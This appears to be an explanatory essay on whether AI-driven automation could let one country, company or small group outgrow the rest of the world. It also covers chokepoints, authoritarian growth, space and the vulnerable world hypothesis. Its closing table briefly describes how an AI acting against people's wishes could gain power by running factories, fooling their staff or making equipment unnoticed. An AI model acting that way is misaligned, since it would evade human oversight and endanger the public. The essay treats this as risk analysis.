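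Because countries trade, the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a single country. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a leader needs to start with more than half of world output. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight would give the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

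No bloc that size makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. The essay assumes that output would fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its original output in about 19 months. But this result depends heavily on losses being equal, and a country that lost access to ASML's lithography machines might suffer much more than one that lost a furniture supplier. Forethought thinks a leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

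Potential members of a winning bloc might also worry that they would be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. But a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

The essay deliberately leaves out war. Countries that saw themselves becoming irrelevant might attack while they still had a chance, and the leader's factories would be obvious targets.

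### Can the leader keep its technology to itself?

Forethought was least sure how to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Inventing a technology is slow and expensive, but a follower can buy the product and take it apart. Japan and China both grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods that other countries had developed.

Copying is harder to prevent because, even if the United States leads in AI, most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials will be elsewhere. An American AI company could earn a great deal by selling its system to German manufacturers, and the system could show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. The American government could ban such sales, but it would lose revenue and the customers might buy from Chinese companies instead.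 Forethought expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States in this case, so dispersed production would make it harder for one country to dominate.

American companies might still end up owning the German factories. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter compared this to the colonial period, when Europeans built factories, mines and railways on other people's land and kept much of the benefit. The essayist found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that the German government could tax production on its territory. The colonies had no such power over their rulers. Hosting a plant therefore gives a country some power, provided it can defend its right to tax.

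The same commenter thought copying would be too slow. If AI sped up progress a hundredfold in one country, human engineers elsewhere would take months or years to understand its products, which would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. The author replied that lagging countries would have AI too, perhaps the leader's own if American companies competed to sell it. They could also catch up if the burst of software progress ended years before industrial growth did.

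They nearly agreed that the test was whether the leader could get more than half of the world's useful physical capital before others had comparable AI. That would be hard with today's production methods. Binder's fully automated economy takes at least nine months to double, so a leader with 5% of the world's capital would have at most about 8% after six months, even if no one else's capital grew. The leader would need much faster ways to build factories. The commenter thought there was a more than 5% chance that very advanced AI could develop something like nanotechnology within three months, and the author agreed.

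Companies that hold a chokepoint could also demand a share of the gains. An AI leader would want ASML's machines and know-how, and ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter expected the leader to get around this by buying the company, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. ASML's position is unusually strong, though. Suppliers of robots or raw materials would have less bargaining power because the leader would have more of them to choose from.

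Which countries gain may therefore depend on which stage of production limits progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider three possibilities. If better software is enough to make AI progress very fast, power would be concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If chips also have to improve, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If the world also needs many more chip factories, power would spread more widely, and China and the Gulf states might have a larger role because they have strong industry and permissive regulation. Davidson et al. expect software to speed up first because a new model takes about three months to train, while a chip factory takes years to build.

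### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons why authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster: they can make people save more, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Suppose two countries would each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested all their output. If the first reinvests 40%, it grows at 0.32 a year, and if the second reinvests 20%, it grows at 0.16. The first country could start with half the second's output and catch up in a little over four years.

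China also starts from a strong position. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), industrial policy and Party control could give the country a first-mover advantage in automation, including humanoid robots. The commission adds that important innovations often happen on the factory floor, so a country with more factories gets more chances to improve them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast episode, raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to develop advanced AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

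The historical record doesn't show that authoritarian governments are better for growth in general. In *Playing the long game*, Knutsen argues that people who think so tend to point to famous successes, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, the Asian Tigers and present-day China. He thinks the best recent evidence shows that democracies grow faster on average. But an average over many countries and decades may be a poor guide to a race between two large powers, and building heavy industry may be one of the few things autocracies do better.

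Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that China has a specific weakness, because its weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices reinforce one another. But weak consumer demand largely reflects a high savings rate, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as an advantage. Consumer demand would also matter much less in a fully automated economy like Binder's, which uses most of its output to build more factories. Guo and Xu's argument is therefore more convincing for the next few years than for full automation.

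Central planning might also work better with advanced AI, but a reader of the January podcast doubted that planning would replace prices altogether. An AI could work out what it takes to make a chair without asking a carpenter. Learning how much each person wants a chair would be much harder, because people reveal this partly through what they are willing to pay. A government that mainly wants steel, robots and weapons has less need for this information.

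### From output to military power

More output doesn't automatically give a country control over others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that quantity matters in itself, since a war would be far more destructive with a thousand times as many nuclear warheads in the world. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

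Forethought's January podcast also discusses whether having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, presumably because countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Twice the output would imply such a lead only if the extra output came from better technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, which is three doublings, but American technology isn't 90 years ahead. A country that built twice as many of today's factories could make more weapons without making better ones, and nuclear deterrence might still protect its rivals.

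Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the resources in space, unless the first to arrive could keep others out. In a November podcast, Forethought (2026) discussed whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether that could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or attacking launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expected the United States to build the means to break nuclear deterrence from space but not to use them.

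A single company could keep its secrets and coordinate its trades more easily than a country could. Forethought's 2025 essay supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled every year, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years, even if the rest didn't grow. The essay called success unlikely but "strikingly plausible". Its author later thought it somewhat more plausible, because AI might improve a lot before the company began to build.

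Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, though they might disagree about how. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2029, some companies have robots that mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. These companies can also defend themselves. Democracies fail to agree on a law, authoritarian states nationalise their robot makers, and companies elsewhere ask for permission to defend their home countries. The scenario ends in a war between robotics companies and governments. It shows how a company that supplies itself escapes one of the usual means of control, because a government can't threaten to cut off the company's parts supply.

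### Small groups and cheap weapons

Small groups can't outgrow a country, but they could become dangerous if production were so dispersed that anyone could make a powerful weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons weren't a black ball, largely because their materials are so hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials.

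Among billions of people, a few would probably use such a weapon even if it cost them their lives. Governments can't deter these people or currently watch everyone closely enough to stop them. Bostrom considers holding back dangerous technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be reliable enough. That leaves extremely effective policing to stop attacks before they happen. He imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video, with AI and human officers looking for signs of danger. He acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse this system, and doesn't claim to know that such a destructive technology can be invented.

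A simple formula shows where different policies could reduce the danger:

expected catastrophes a year = N × q × (1 − s) × d

N is the number of people who can make the weapon, q is the share who try to use it each year, s is the share of attempts that police stop, and d is the chance that an attempt they miss causes a catastrophe. Suppose one capable person in a million tries each year, and every attempt that police miss is catastrophic:

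| People able to make the weapon | Attempts | Share police must stop for no more than one catastrophe a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One every 1,000 years | None |
| 1 million | One a year | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a year | 99.999% |

When production is concentrated, few people can make a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe, so a society can get by with ordinary policing. If a billion people could make one and there were 1,000 attempts a year, even a surveillance system that stopped 99.9% of them would allow one catastrophe a year.

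In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority deciding whom to protect. His examples include secure software, better air filtering and early detection of disease. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He argues that places where defence is easy, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to allow more freedom, and he fears that AI-powered surveillance could make concentrated power permanent.

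Disease shows how such defences could work. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak grows. If cleaner indoor air and other measures prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, even if nobody identifies who started it. These measures work best if people install them before an outbreak. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

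Buterin returned to this in 2025, in a reply to the AI 2027 scenario. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then. That depends on the second-strongest AI having access to factories, on someone choosing to build defences in time, and on good defences being possible at all. Air filters, for example, would not protect a city from the home-made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined.

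Defences that people use locally can be made elsewhere. Large factories could make millions of identical filters cheaply, as they do with solar panels, while countries keep some local capacity in reserve for emergencies like the mask shortage of early 2020.

Even Buterin would use concentrated production to slow AI in an emergency. In January 2025 he suggested fitting industrial-scale AI hardware with a chip that needs fresh approval from several international bodies every week. By withholding approval, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The approval would apply to all the machines or none, so nobody could use it to favour an ally. This would be far easier to set up while only a few companies make advanced chips.

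Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* discusses four older scenarios by the futurist Jamais Cascio. They differ in whether control of nanotechnology is centralised or spread among many people, and in whether society is cautious or eager to use it. Foresight, which promotes nanotechnology, concentrates on the two decentralised scenarios.

Cascio called the eager version "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". Widespread knowledge and equipment might make the world safer, because more people could recognise and respond to accidents and attacks, but they might also let a few angry people cause enormous destruction without warning. Cascio leaned towards the hopeful outcome, but accepted that humanity wouldn't last long if everyone knew how to make a device that could blow up the planet. Cascio also thought secrecy was dangerous, because if information leaks to determined attackers but not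 to the people who could defend against them, society gets the risks of openness without the benefits.

In the cautious version, people use nanotechnology to fight poverty, hunger and global warming, and a well-equipped public can resist power-hungry individuals and overreaching states. Cascio thought this was the least likely of the four. Foresight Institute hoped that open methods might provide both privacy and security, but presented this as an idea to explore.

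Cascio's hope and Bostrom's fear differ mainly over how much damage one attacker can do. Giving everyone better equipment may help if thousands of defenders can limit the damage from each attack. But if one successful attack is enough to destroy a civilisation, more defenders can't make up for even one extra attacker they fail to stop.

| Holder of power | If production is concentrated | If production is dispersed |
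|---|---|---|
| An AI acting against people's wishes | Restrained while it has to buy from plants whose staff can recognise a dangerous order; strengthened if it runs the plants or can fool the staff | Strengthened if it can make equipment unnoticed, or if one AI model runs most of the plants; restrained if independent owners can refuse to help |
| A leading state or company | Strengthened if it controls the plants or a chokepoint; restrained if a rival does | Restrained by copying, local taxes and other countries' factories; strengthened if it still owns the designs, the AI or the plants |
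| Small groups and individuals | Restrained because suppliers can refuse them, which also leaves peaceful users dependent on those suppliers | Strengthened in both attack and defence, with the greatest danger where one successful attack is enough |
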